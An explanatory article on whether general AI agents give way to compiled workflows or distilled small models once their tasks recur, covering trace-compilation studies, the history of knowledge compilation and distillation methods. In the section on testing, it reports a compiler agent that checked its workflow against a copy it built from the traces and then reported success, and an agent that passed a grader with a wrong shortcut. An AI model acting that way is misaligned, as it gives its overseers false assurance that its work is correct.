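# Do general AI agents become narrow fixed policies once their tasks stabilize?

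## What it means for a general agent to become a narrow fixed policy

A general AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses its own steps and can attempt tasks it was not built for. Narrowing means replacing such an agent, on a recurring task, with a cheaper system that is derived from it and can do little else. The replacement may be a program compiled from records of the agent's past runs, or a small model trained to copy the agent. The motive is to save the time and money the agent spends working out a familiar task from scratch each time. It is unclear whether general agents will end up working mainly on new tasks, with simpler systems taking over once a task stabilizes. The answer affects what AI systems cost and how well anyone can check what they will do.

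### One request, three systems

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone user who makes much the same request of an assistant each week: tomorrow is a holiday, so the wake-up alarm should ring thirty minutes later than usual and all the other alarms should stay off. The alarm and the direction and size of the shift vary from week to week, but the procedure stays the same. The assistant reads the alarms, finds the one the user means, computes the new time, sets it, switches off the rest and confirms.

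A general agent completes the task by exploring. It looks up what the alarm app can do, reads the documentation, calls an operation, checks the result and corrects itself if it looks wrong. The following week it repeats all of this, because it keeps nothing from the previous run. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran a version of the task in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and their agent needed about eight model calls and 38 seconds per request.

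A hand-written script would perform the same operations using almost no compute, but it would probably break the first time the user phrased the request differently and named another alarm.

A small trained model falls somewhere between the two. The owner collects many runs of the agent and trains a compact model to produce the same actions from the same requests. This model can handle some variation in wording, but it shouldn't be expected to do unrelated tasks, such as booking a train. It is also cheap to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, puts the cost of serving a model with 7 billion parameters at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

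A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, so the agent, the script and the small model all have one. A fixed policy no longer changes in use and does no new planning when it runs. A trace is the record of one agent run, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that providers use to measure and bill model use. Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs by reducing some measure of the difference between the two models' outputs.

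García-Carrasco and colleagues built a hybrid called a compiled workflow, which is a program made from the agent's traces that calls a model only at declared points, or never. Their alarm workflow uses a specialised decision model only to determine which kind of alarm the user means and whether it should move earlier or later. Ordinary code does everything else, in 0.6 seconds. The workflow succeeded on all ten test cases and the agent on nine, but this difference means very little. In its one failure, the agent set the right alarm to the right time and disabled the right others, then returned a value where the task expected none.

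### Breadth, adaptation and form

The term "narrow fixed policy" conflates three properties of a system. Breadth is the range of tasks the system can do competently. Adaptation is whether the rule it follows changes while it is in use. Form is what the rule consists of, which may be code that a person can read or neural network weights, which nobody can read in the same way. A narrow fixed policy covers few tasks and doesn't change, but it can take either form, though people who use the term often seem to have a script in mind. Four cases show how easily these properties can vary independently.

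| System | Breadth | Does the rule change in use? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with frozen weights | Broad | No | Weights |
| Thermostat | Narrow | No | A simple mechanism or a few lines of code |
| Script that calls a model once | Usually narrow | No | Code, with weights at one point |
| Narrow model retrained daily | Narrow | Yes, once a day | Weights |

Once a developer stops training a language model, the same weights turn text into text for every user. In that sense the frozen model is as fixed as the thermostat, but it is also about as general as software currently gets. The second condition in the definition of a fixed policy is that the system does no fresh planning. An agent that runs on a frozen model plans afresh on every request, so freezing the weights does not make the agent narrower.

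A thermostat applies the same rule, "heat below 19 degrees", all day, although its responses to changes in temperature can look like adaptation.

How narrow the script is depends on what its code allows the model's answer to do. In the alarm workflow, the model picks from a list that the program declares, and an answer outside the list stops the run. García-Carrasco and colleagues also tested another arrangement that makes exactly one model call per task. It puts all the traces for a type of task into a prompt, adds the new request, and runs whatever Python program the model returns. It solved all 30 test cases, at three times the agent's average cost. Because that single call produces the entire procedure, the number of model calls is a poor measure of narrowness. A better test is whether the model or a program is in control. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* distinguishes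 "language model agency", in which the model orchestrates the tool calls, from "code agency", in which a controller program does so and calls models along the way.

A model retrained every midnight is fixed during each day but changes over the course of a month. If an inspector approves it on Monday, the approval covers only Monday's version.

Model size is also separate from narrowness. A small model straight from its developer will attempt almost any task, often badly. It becomes narrow when someone specialises it or restricts what it may do, so a firm that moves from large models to small ones cuts its costs but doesn't necessarily make its agents narrower.

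### Five claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis that general agents become narrow fixed policies once their tasks stabilize needs all of the following to hold:

1. Recurrence: much of the work that deployed agents do repeats.
2. Capture: someone can turn the repeating work into a narrower system that does it about as well.
3. Cost: the captured version is cheaper, counting what it takes to build.
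4. Survival: the captured version keeps working when its surroundings change, or its owner can repair it cheaply.
5. Adoption: firms actually make the switch.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* holds that agent applications use language models for a few specialised tasks "repetitively and with little variation". This is a plausible premise of the paper's argument rather than a measurement of what agents do. It also applies more to the steps of a job than to whole jobs. A programming agent may never see the same bug twice and still format the same kind of tool call ten thousand times. Repetition among steps supports using a small model for particular steps, but replacing the whole agent requires that whole requests recur, as the alarm request does. AppWorld cannot show how common that is, because its task generators produce repetition by design.

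The evidence for capture is stronger. García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiled workflows solved all 30 test cases across three types of task: changing alarms, following musicians of a given genre, and removing old songs from a music library. The song-removal workflow needed no model calls. The test cases used new users, databases and dates, but every test instruction had already appeared in at least one trace, so the results are weak evidence about how the workflows would handle new kinds of request. When the compiler had only one alarm trace, the workflow solved four in ten cases, because one trace doesn't show which details vary.

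Another objection, which *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes and disputes, is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any task that uses general language, because broad understanding helps even on narrow work. If so, distillation always loses some performance. The objection is weaker for the song workflow, where the remaining work is to read a year from a sentence and filter a list, than it would be for a task like replying to complaints.

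The cost claim depends on how often a workflow runs. The alarm workflow costs about six cents to build and recovers that after 41 runs. One person making one request a week would need over nine months to save six cents, so no individual would bother building it. A provider that serves the same request to thousands of people could recover the money within a day, and the tests with new users suggest that one workflow could serve many of them.

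The experiment did not test survival, which is separate from capture, because the apps behaved the same way during the tests as they had during the traces. Finally, cost alone does not determine adoption. A firm may forgo a saving because its engineers have more important work, or may narrow a task that saves little because its customers will not wait 38 seconds. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* concedes that practice in 2025 went against its recommendation. Agents typically sent their requests to one large general model in the cloud, and the industry had invested an estimated $57 billion in the infrastructure that hosts such models.

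### A falling share is not a falling total

If all five claims hold, general agents would handle a smaller share of runs, but they could still handle more runs in total. If a firm has V runs in a year and moves a fraction n of them to narrowed systems, general agents handle the remaining (1 − n)V. Suppose a firm starts with 1,000 runs a year, all handled by general agents, and grows to 10,000, with 80% handled by narrowed systems. The general agents' share falls from 100% to 20%, but their workload doubles to 2,000 runs.

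The unit of measurement matters as much, because an agent can handle few of a firm's runs and still account for most of its costs. In the experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the agent took in about 90,000 tokens per run and the compiled workflow about 450. If a firm with those averages moved nine in ten runs to workflows, the agent would still account for about 96% of its input tokens and about 94% of its running costs.

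Narrowing also creates work for general agents. Agents have to produce the traces (14 runs for the alarms), and the compiler that turned those traces into a workflow was itself a general agent on the same underlying model. This work grows as a firm narrows more tasks and rebuilds the workflows more often.

Many proposals concern only the share of work done by large models, not the total amount. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default for most agent pipelines, with large ones as a fallback for cases such as multi-step reasoning or safety-critical judgment. A firm could follow that advice and still buy more large-model use every year if its total workload grew fast enough. The distinction also matters for risk, because a general system that handles only one run in fifty is still in use. This bears on Eric Drexler's picture of advanced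 AI as a collection of bounded services.

### Knowledge compilation and the utility problem

The idea that general problem-solving turns into specialised routine predates language models. Anderson (1981), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed it as a theory of how people learn, within a computer model called ACT. ACT consists of productions, which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A beginner holds facts about a skill in memory and slowly applies them through general-purpose rules. Practice then triggers what Anderson calls knowledge compilation, which has two parts. Composition merges rules that fire in sequence into a single rule. Proceduralization writes the remembered facts into the rule, so the learner no longer has to recall them.

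Anderson illustrates this with a memory experiment. People memorise a few letters, say A, J and N, and then judge whether a letter on a screen belongs to the set. At first they take longer when the set is larger, because a general rule compares the letter with the whole set they hold in mind. This effect fades after long practice with the same set. In the model, proceduralization has by then produced rules such as "if the letter is an A, say yes", which take the same time whatever the size of the set.

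Anderson noted that composition can shape behaviour after half a dozen trials, while fully specialised rules take hundreds. He inferred that the mind avoids committing to one task without ample evidence that the task will recur, which is close to a break-even rule. In the theory, the general rules remain alongside the compiled ones, and whichever finishes first determines the response. A person who has automated a skill can therefore still reason about it, whereas a firm that replaces its agent with a script keeps that ability only if it also keeps the agent.

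Soar, a general problem-solving program from the same period, learned in a similar way (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985, *Chunking in Soar*). When its rules did not determine what to do next, it set up a subgoal and searched for an answer. It then stored a new rule, called a chunk, whose conditions were the features of the situation that mattered to the search and whose action was the result. When a similar situation came up, Soar applied the chunk instead of searching.

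The savings could be very large, but mostly when the same task was repeated. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) describes a version of Soar that configured VAX computers. Its solutions were 20 to 200 times shorter on repeats of the same task, but it benefited little on different tasks. In a system that designed sorting algorithms, chunking cut the number of decisions by 90 to 97% when Soar designed the same algorithm again, and by at most 20% when it designed a different one.

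Shorter solutions were not always faster, however. A program with stored rules must check at each decision whether any of them applies, which takes time even when none does. Researchers call this the utility problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that the cumulative effort saved by applying stored knowledge must exceed the cumulative effort of testing whether it applies. Write p for the fraction of decisions in which a rule applies, s for the effort it saves when it does, and m for the effort of each test. The rule is worth keeping only if ps > m. A rule that saves 100 steps, applies once in 200 decisions and takes one step to test loses half a step per decision on average.

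Minton's program PRODIGY dealt with this by monitoring each new rule and discarding those that took more time than they saved. In a *Book Review* of Minton's monograph on the system, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules, and that these rules made it two to three times faster, close to the speedup from hand-written rules.

In Soar, the problem came from individual rules that took a lot of computation to test. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) compares eight tasks before and after chunking. Chunking cut the number of steps in every task by at least a factor of five, but four tasks ran no faster overall, and one of them, a magic-square puzzle, took four times as long. Those four were the only such cases among several dozen tasks in Soar's history.

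Compiled workflows have their own version of the cost m, because a firm with 500 of them must decide which one, if any, applies to each incoming request. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran each workflow only on requests they already knew to be of the right type and left the matching component to future work, so their 98-fold saving on the median run does not include this cost. The saving would change little if a short call to a cheap model could do the matching, but much of it would be lost if a large model had to read every request closely.

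A stored solution can also be worse than the one a fresh search would find. Psychologists call this effect in people Einstellung. Students who had just solved a series of geometry problems by a long method kept using it on a problem with a much shorter proof. Tambe and Rosenbloom (1993), in *On Masking Effect*, found the same thing in a simulated robot that learned routes to hiding places. In a new position, the robot followed its stored plan to a distant wall and missed a closer one that it would have found by planning again. It still hid, but later than it could have. This masking is hard to repair because methods that correct a bad rule after a failure are triggered only when something fails. Similarly, if a phone gained a holiday mode that did the whole job in one step, a stored alarm workflow would keep moving and disabling alarms one by one, and every run would count as a success.

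## Turning an agent's past runs into a program

Soar could turn a search into a rule because the search consisted of rules, which let the program work out which features of the situation the answer had depended on. A language-model agent leaves only a transcript, so compiling its runs into a program mostly means recovering information that the transcript lacks. For example, the transcript of an alarm request shows that the agent moved one alarm by 40 minutes, but not whether next week's request will also be for 40 minutes or which earlier calls the change relied on.

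The methods research groups published in 2026 share most of their steps. They collect successful runs, separate the values that change between runs from those that don't, and work out which calls depend on which. They then write the procedure as code, keep a model call for decisions that can't be coded, and test the program on cases that weren't used to build it.

### Collecting runs and removing the noise

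García-Carrasco and colleagues generated 76 distinct cases from their three AppWorld task families (alarms, artists and songs). They held back ten cases per family for testing and had an agent do the other 46 to produce the traces. Every trace they compiled came from a successful run. This is normal practice, since a failed run records a procedure nobody wants repeated, but it limits where compilation can work. Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-DISCO* that if even the best models rarely succeed at a task, there may be too few successful runs to compile.

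Successful runs still contain a lot of wasted effort. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) examined agent runs from 56 recurring AppWorld scenarios. In the median scenario, 51% of calls were documentation lookups or exact repeats of earlier calls. This is a rough measure of waste, because an agent may have good reason to reread a record after changing it.

Repetition can also be part of the task. An agent that calls a search operation five times may be retrying a failed search, looking up five songs, or paging through one list of results. El Yadouni and Li's compiler distinguishes these cases by the calls' arguments. If the arguments change until a call succeeds, it keeps only the last call. If every call names a different song, it keeps them all and lets them run in parallel. If the query stays the same while the page number increases from 0 to 1 to 2, it writes a loop.

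### What varies and what depends on what

The compiler then has to decide which values in a trace are part of the procedure and which were specific to that run. El Yadouni and Li sort every argument by its origin. An argument may be the same in all runs, come from the user's request, be copied or computed from an earlier result, or need judgment each time. Mistakes can be hard to notice. A program can treat a user's password as a constant because it stays the same between runs, but the access token that a login returns can expire. A program that stored the token might pass its tests and then fail the next morning.

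Comparing runs also reveals loops and branches. Guo and colleagues describe a simulated household agent that opens two drawers, then tries a desk and a bed before it finds a book. In another run, it tries two shelves and two drawers before it finds a mug. Both runs follow the same procedure, though the actions differ: go to the next place, open it if it opens, look for the object, and take the object if it is there.

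A program that copies the actions without the checks between them is brittle. *Lifting Traces to Logic* (Shao, Yin et al., 2026) calls such scripts "state-blind". For example, a script that opens the fridge and picks up the apple fails when the fridge contains no apple. Robotic process automation, which replays recorded clicks, has much the same weakness. The paper's method adds the missing check to the program, so that it searches elsewhere if the apple isn't in the fridge.

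Guo and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, to test how much it matters to merge runs before writing code. They compiled runs into callable routines (skills) for an agent to use. Without skills, the agent succeeded on 96.3% of test tasks. Merging similar fragments from many runs gave five skills and raised success to 99.3%. Compiling each run separately gave 43 overlapping skills and lowered success to 53.0%, partly because the agent picked the wrong variant.

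Dependencies between calls are harder to recover, because one call can follow another without depending on it. An agent may log in, read some documentation and then request a payment. The payment uses the token from the login but nothing from the documentation. El Yadouni and Li accept a dependency only if the later call uses a value that could only have come from the earlier one. The compiler has to rule out the user's request, default settings and every other previous call, and it records the evidence for each dependency it accepts. If two sources remain possible, it marks the link as "suspected" and doesn't let it constrain the order of the program.

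A simplified, purely mechanical version of this rule found 94% of the real dependencies in T1, a collection of synthetic travel-planning conversations whose dependencies are known. About 93% of the dependencies it reported were real. Treating every pair of consecutive calls as dependent found 91% of the real dependencies, but only 58% of those it reported were real.

This support for the rule is weaker than it appears. The mechanical exclusion test left about eight possible sources on average, and the program chose the most recent. When El Yadouni and Li chose at random among those sources instead, precision fell from 93% to 40%. The experiment therefore shows that recent calls are good guesses in this data. The full exclusion test, which a language model carries out, scored 99% on 250 dependencies, but the researchers ran it only once and did not release its individual predictions.

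### Code, choices and open-ended text

Each step now has to become something a machine can run. García-Carrasco and colleagues sort steps by the range of values they can produce, which gives the workflow three types of node.

| Node | What it does | What runs it | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE | Calls an operation or computes from values at hand | Code | The state of the system it changes |
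| DECIDE | Picks from a set of options, or gives a score or probability | A decision model | The options the node declares |
| GENERATE | Writes a value that no list could cover in advance | A generative model | Its format only |

A small program called the engine follows the graph from node to node, and free text from a GENERATE node can never determine the next step. An owner or reviewer can therefore read the workflow before running it, see where each answer leads and find every model call, though the workflow may still be wrong.

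Other compilers divide the work between code and model calls in a similar way. *Compiled AI* (2026) fixes the format and trigger of each model call when it writes the program, and uses these calls only for narrow jobs such as extracting facts from clinical notes. In *FlashScript*, by Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026), model calls must return a declared type of value, such as a yes or no. The paper's example is an analyst who updates a workbook of rental listings every Monday. A model matches "LA" to the Los Angeles sheet, judges whether a listing looks like a scam, and writes the closing message, while code does everything else.

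Some of those model calls can be eliminated too. The program can store the match between "LA" and its sheet and call a model only for names it hasn't stored. A rule that flags any request for payment before a viewing could replace the scam judgment, although it would miss other kinds of scams. Sabouri and colleagues also combine independent questions into one call.

García-Carrasco and colleagues used an agent with ordinary file and shell tools as the compiler. It received the traces, the rules for writing a workflow, a short description of how the workflow would run, and a working copy of AppWorld that contained only the traced cases. Nobody told it what the tasks were. It wrote a workflow, ran it in the copy, compared the resulting changes with those in the traces, and corrected the workflow where they differed. This took three to five minutes per family.

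The finished workflows had 20 nodes for artists, 16 for alarms and 13 for songs, and none used GENERATE. They succeeded on all 30 held-out cases, and the agent succeeded on 29. With only 30 cases, the workflows' true success rate could be as low as 90%, so the result supports saying that they work about as well as the agent, but not that they work better.

### Why a year becomes code and a genre does not

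A typical request in the song family is to remove all songs released before 2021. The request contains every detail that varies within the family, so a simple text pattern can find the year and the word "before", and the workflow needs only EXECUTE nodes.

Requests in the artist family include following all the classical artists on Spotify who have at least 22 followers. Code can extract the 22, but "classical" refers to a category in Spotify's data, and the categories in a future user's data aren't available when the compiler writes the program. The workflow therefore reads the available genres at run time, and a DECIDE node picks the one the user means. Exact text matching would fail if the user wrote "rap" and the label was "hip-hop", and a GENERATE node might write a genre name that isn't in the data.

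The alarm family falls in between. Its workflow has the model make two decisions, and in both the model only turns a phrase into a label for ordinary code to use. Code could probably have made one of these decisions, the choice between "earlier" and "later", because the sentence contains one word or the other.

The boundary between code and model calls also depends on the compiler and the traces it is given. When García-Carrasco and colleagues recompiled the song traces, the new workflows used a DECIDE node to interpret the comparison that the original had handled in code. With only three song traces, the compiler used a GENERATE node to read the year. All of these versions passed every held-out test. Whether a step needs a model is therefore partly the compiler's judgment, and a later version may be able to remove the call.

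### How many runs are enough

García-Carrasco and colleagues repeated the compilation with fewer traces. One trace was enough for the artist family, whose requests differ only in a genre and a number. With one trace, the song workflow solved two of ten held-out cases and the alarm workflow solved four. With three or more, both solved all ten.

In the alarm family, the compiler's trace contained only one type of alarm and one direction, and the compiler treated both as fixed parts of the procedure. The resulting program still did most of the work correctly, passing 59 of 80 individual checks, but it did not let the user ask for a different type or direction.

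These results don't show that three traces are enough in general. Each family had only six or eight distinct instructions, all from one template, and the held-out cases used new data with instructions that already appeared in the full set of traces. Compiling from three traces probably gives slightly stronger evidence of generalization, because three traces can't cover six instructions, but the unseen instructions would still differ only in their values. If real users varied their requests in ways the first three traces didn't contain, adding seven similar traces wouldn't help.

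*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about what happens when the request itself changes. Its system writes a program for one task, declares the program's parameters, and tries to solve related tasks by supplying new values. This worked for 92.6% of a set of school mathematics problems in which only names and numbers changed. The researchers also altered questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. For example, a question about the oldest Blu-ray in a spreadsheet might become one about the oldest DVD or the second-oldest Blu-ray. Existing programs solved only 20.1% of these variants, and the general model had to write or revise a program for the rest. Many of these changes alter the procedure as well as the data, even though they would seem trivial to a person.

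A description of the task can make up for a shortage of runs. Sabouri and colleagues tested this on 120 data-analysis tasks from WorkBench, a benchmark of office work, with ten versions of each of 12 request templates. A coding agent wrote programs from a single successful run, from the template, or from both. Programs written from the run alone worked on the case they came from but often failed on unseen ones. Programs written from the template alone were accurate. Adding the run to the template cut the average number of model calls from 1.8 to 1.5, because the run showed which answers the program could safely store.

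This fits the one-trace failures in AppWorld. The compiler needs information about which parts of a task can vary, and a sentence with blanks for those parts can provide it as well as several runs can. An owner who already knows which parts vary may need very few traces.

Programs written with both the template and the run were correct on all 120 tasks in each of three repetitions. The original agent got 79% of tasks right all three times, and an agent with written instructions for each template got 96%. The programs used about 70 times fewer input tokens. They also solved all 108 instances that were not used to write them, but these came from the same templates, so they test new values much more than new kinds of request.

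The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, while the coding agent that wrote the programs ran on the much stronger Opus 5.5. Part of the gain may come from having a strong model solve the problem once instead of a weaker one solving it every time. That is a good reason to compile, but it makes the experiment a poor measure of what compilation adds when the model stays the same.

### Testing the program, and a shortcut that passed

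A compiler that tests its own work can wrongly report success. In an early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the compiler built a copy of the artists it had found in the traces, ran its workflow against the copy, and reported success. The workflow matched the copy because both came from the same traces. The researchers then added a rule that every operation must use the real system. Another early workflow made all the right changes but never marked the task complete in AppWorld.

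Live testing isn't always possible, since few owners can put a customer's account back to the way it was last Tuesday. Shao and colleagues check programs against recorded runs instead. For each run, they count the points from which the program would reproduce the agent's remaining actions. Their compiler looks for the program that maximises

total matching points − λ × program size,

where λ sets how much each unit of size counts against the program. The penalty discourages a program that merely lists every recorded run as a special case. A weakness of this test is that it rewards agreement with the record, so it can't detect a mistake that the original agent made consistently.

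Qi and colleagues have the model invent variants of the task and solve them alongside the original. The system rejects a program if its answer stays the same when a new parameter value should change it. When they removed this check in a test on office tasks with loops, the share of records written correctly fell from 63% to zero. One program ignored the details of each record. The same model writes the program and the variants, though, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both.

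Sabouri and colleagues found a mistake that had already passed a benchmark's grader. One WorkBench template asks the agent to compare the percentage growth of a metric. In the run they chose as a reference, the agent compared sums instead. Both methods gave the same answer for that data, so the grader accepted the run. The coding agent then copied the shortcut into the written instructions for later runs. With those instructions, the agent's accuracy on the template was 67%, compared with 87% for an agent without instructions.

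The compiled program didn't contain the error. The compilation procedure required the coding agent to plan before writing code, and the agent found and corrected the discrepancy while planning. This is only one case, and the agent had the request template as well as the run, which probably helped. The case does show that a correct result is weak evidence of a correct procedure. This matters more for a program than for an agent, because an agent may choose a different method next time. Qi and colleagues warn that a stored program can repeat a wrong action across many inputs, and recommend that people review programs that take consequential actions.

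### When the compiler should refuse

Sometimes an agent's logs don't contain enough information to write a safe program. El Yadouni and Li tried to compile a task that took songs from a to-do list and changed a Spotify playlist. The agent made 106 calls across three runs, and in each run it read the documentation for both adding and removing songs, but the logs did not show which it then did. Since the two actions have opposite effects on a user's library, the compiler produced no program. Under its instructions, the compiler also could not leave such a choice to a model at run time.

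The ambiguity came largely from the logging. The exported traces used the same name for viewing a playlist, adding a song and removing one, and they omitted the song identifiers. Fuller logs would probably have resolved it. A firm that hopes to compile its agents' work into a program later therefore has a reason to keep detailed logs.

El Yadouni and Li had more success with requests for money on Venmo, a payment app. Three runs contained 34 calls, and the compiled version needed 11. To see how the workflow handled unfamiliar cases, they tested it on each run in turn, allowing it to use only the methods of finding a recipient that appeared in the other two. It succeeded in two cases, passing all seven tests in each, and failed in the other, passing one of seven. In the failed case, the recipient was not among the user's Venmo friends, and neither of the other runs had searched the phone's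 contacts, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money.

They first concluded that a working program needed both ways of finding a recipient. Running the program showed that searching the phone's contacts was enough in all three cases. A trace records only the steps an agent took, not the alternatives it could have taken, so a program compiled from it may include unnecessary steps.

Refusing is safer than guessing about someone's money, but it reduces how much work an owner can compile. El Yadouni and Li attempted only two of their 56 scenarios and compiled one. They also had to translate the workflow into calls by hand and write special rules to interpret the requests. We don't know how often a careful compiler would refuse a firm's real tasks. That rate matters more to the hypothesis than the success rate on tasks that researchers chose because they repeat.

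### Skills and memory leave the model in control

Firms can reuse an agent's experience without turning it into a program. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes folders of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent finds and loads when a task needs them. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) extract common routines from past web tasks, replace details such as "dry cat food" with placeholders, and add the routines to the agent's prompt as text. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, their agent succeeded on 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no human-written workflows.

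In these systems the model still reads the guidance and decides each step. It can therefore handle cases the guidance doesn't cover, but it can also misread the guidance or make a new mistake. In experiments by Sabouri and colleagues, agents with correct written instructions sometimes added a column of numbers incorrectly. When the researchers combined several requests into one prompt, the agent's accuracy fell to about 23%, and it appeared to mix up the instructions for different requests. The compiled programs made no errors on the same prompts.

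Qi and colleagues compared the two uses of past runs more directly, in a simulated telecom help desk. An agent with no record of earlier runs succeeded 60% of the time. An agent with transcripts of those runs in its prompt succeeded 67% of the time, and a program written from the same transcripts succeeded 79% of the time. The program ran on different supporting software from the agents, which may explain some of its advantage.

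*AgentPRO* (Ren and Wang, 2026) takes an intermediate approach. It uses past runs to decide which steps an agent should group together and which operations it is likely to need, but a model still writes new code on every run. On 115 AppWorld tasks that the ordinary agent had already solved, it completed 110 and cut token use by 42%. This saves much less than a compiled workflow does, but it doesn't require the same procedure to come up again.

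A written skill can also be a step toward a program. Haldar, a blogger who writes about agent tools, had an agent search old blog posts every day for one worth sharing again and draft a LinkedIn post about it. The instructions began as a skill in plain English because it wasn't clear in advance which steps would need judgment. After many runs, Haldar gave the skill and its traces to a strong model and asked it to turn the stable parts into code. The resulting program calls a model only to choose a post and write the draft, and it uses 94% fewer tokens. Haldar informally judged the quality to be about the same.

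The skills that Guo and colleagues compiled combine both approaches, since each skill is a tested program but an agent chooses which one to call. Merging the runs mattered more for accuracy than writing the result as code. The agent succeeded on 97.0% of the ALFWorld tasks when it had the merged procedures as plain text, and on 99.3% when it had them as code. Weaker models gained the most. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, succeeded on 54.5% of the tasks on its own and, without further training, on 98.5% with skills that the larger GPT-4o had compiled.

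## Training a small model to copy a large agent

In the household experiments by Guo and colleagues, a small model did well because it could call routines that a larger model had compiled. Distillation instead trains the small model to reproduce the larger model's behaviour itself. The owner doesn't have to write a program or work out which steps vary, so the method suits tasks that code handles badly, such as replying to complaints. However, a small model that matches the larger one on familiar cases may have lost abilities that those cases don't test.

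### Copying the teacher's outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. In the simplest form of distillation, the owner collects text that the teacher wrote and trains the student to give each of those tokens a high probability. If the owner can also see the teacher's probabilities, the student learns more from each position, because the probabilities show which other tokens were nearly as likely.

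KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For probabilities P and Q over the same options, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) × ln( P(c) / Q(c) ),

where the sum runs over every option c. It is zero when P and Q agree. Suppose the teacher chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the student chooses each half the time. With the teacher as P, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With the student as P, it is about 0.51.

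The order of teacher and student in the KL divergence matters for small students, which often can't match everything the teacher does. Forward KL, which puts the teacher first, mainly penalises the student for neglecting things the teacher does often, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for doing things the teacher would almost never do. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) explains that forward KL can leave a small student producing text the teacher would be unlikely to produce, while reverse KL tends to give better but less varied text. In the paper's experiments, the best choice depended on the task.

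Write h for the request plus everything written so far, and p_T and p_S for the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. Imitation from fixed records then minimises

the average, over recorded outputs, of Σ D( p_T(· | h) ‖ p_S(· | h) ),

where the sum runs over the positions in each output. Some versions also divide by the output's length.

### Two buttons and one slip

This objective covers only the situations in the records. Suppose an agent has to get through 20 screens, each with two buttons, Continue and Menu. Continue leads to the next screen. Menu opens a menu, and while the menu is open, Continue does nothing and a second press of Menu closes it. The teacher presses the wrong button once in a thousand presses, and the owner keeps only the runs without mistakes. The records therefore show the teacher pressing Continue on every screen and never include an open menu.

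A student trained on these records learns to press Continue 99% of the time. Its loss is below 0.01 per screen, which is close to perfect. But the chance of 20 presses without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. In the other 18% of runs, the student opens the menu, which its training didn't cover. If it still presses Continue 99% of the time there, it will need 100 presses on average to get out.

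*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, where it is known as compounding errors. Small errors lead a robot into states that its demonstrations rarely include, where it makes more errors.

Language-model agents get stuck in a similar way. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), Cao, Sathe and colleagues trained small models on successful runs by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. While looking up a fact on the web, one small model with 1.7 billion parameters kept repeating almost the same search after it had failed. The problem was worse in smaller models and longer runs. It also appeared on tasks from the training set, so unfamiliar questions can't be the whole cause.

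Penalising repeated words as the student wrote its answers barely helped, and a strong penalty lowered accuracy. Letting the student attempt each task and then training it to prefer the teacher's run to its own worked better. The correction was stronger when the student's run was repetitive or wrong. Across eight students, this method raised accuracy by almost five percentage points over plain imitation and cut token use by about a fifth.

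### Scoring the student's own attempts

A more general remedy is to ask the teacher what to do in the situations the student reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method of this kind, called DAgger, and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. The student acts, the teacher supplies the right action for each state the student reached, and the student trains again with those examples added.

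On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. The student writes, and the teacher scores each token. In the version that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, training minimises

the average, over outputs the student writes, of Σ D( p_S(· | h) ‖ p_T(· | h) ).

This objective differs from the earlier one in the direction of the divergence and, more importantly, in who wrote the text. In the button example, the student now sometimes opens the menu during training. If the teacher would press Menu 99% of the time when the menu is open, the divergence there is about 4.5, compared with 0.014 on an ordinary screen, so training concentrates on the case missing from the records. Once the student has learned to close the menu, a slip adds two presses.

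Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation on summarisation, translation and arithmetic, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. The students improved about twice as much as they did with standard distillation methods. The students already had some training on the tasks, because the teacher's scores are of little use if the student's text is very poor.

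Tools make that condition harder to meet. When a student makes a bad tool call, the wrong result enters its context, and the teacher must score text written in a situation it would rarely reach itself. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *SOD* that the teacher's scores became less reliable as such errors accumulated. Their smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 12% on four maths, science and coding benchmarks before training, compared with the teacher's 62%. Imitating recorded runs lowered the student's average to 9%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 20%. The average reached 24% when they also used reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct results) and gave the teacher's scores less weight at steps where the two models had diverged.

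### NVIDIA's case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that small models are powerful enough for most of the language work inside agents, suit that work better than large models, and cost less. The paper counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below about 10 billion parameters.

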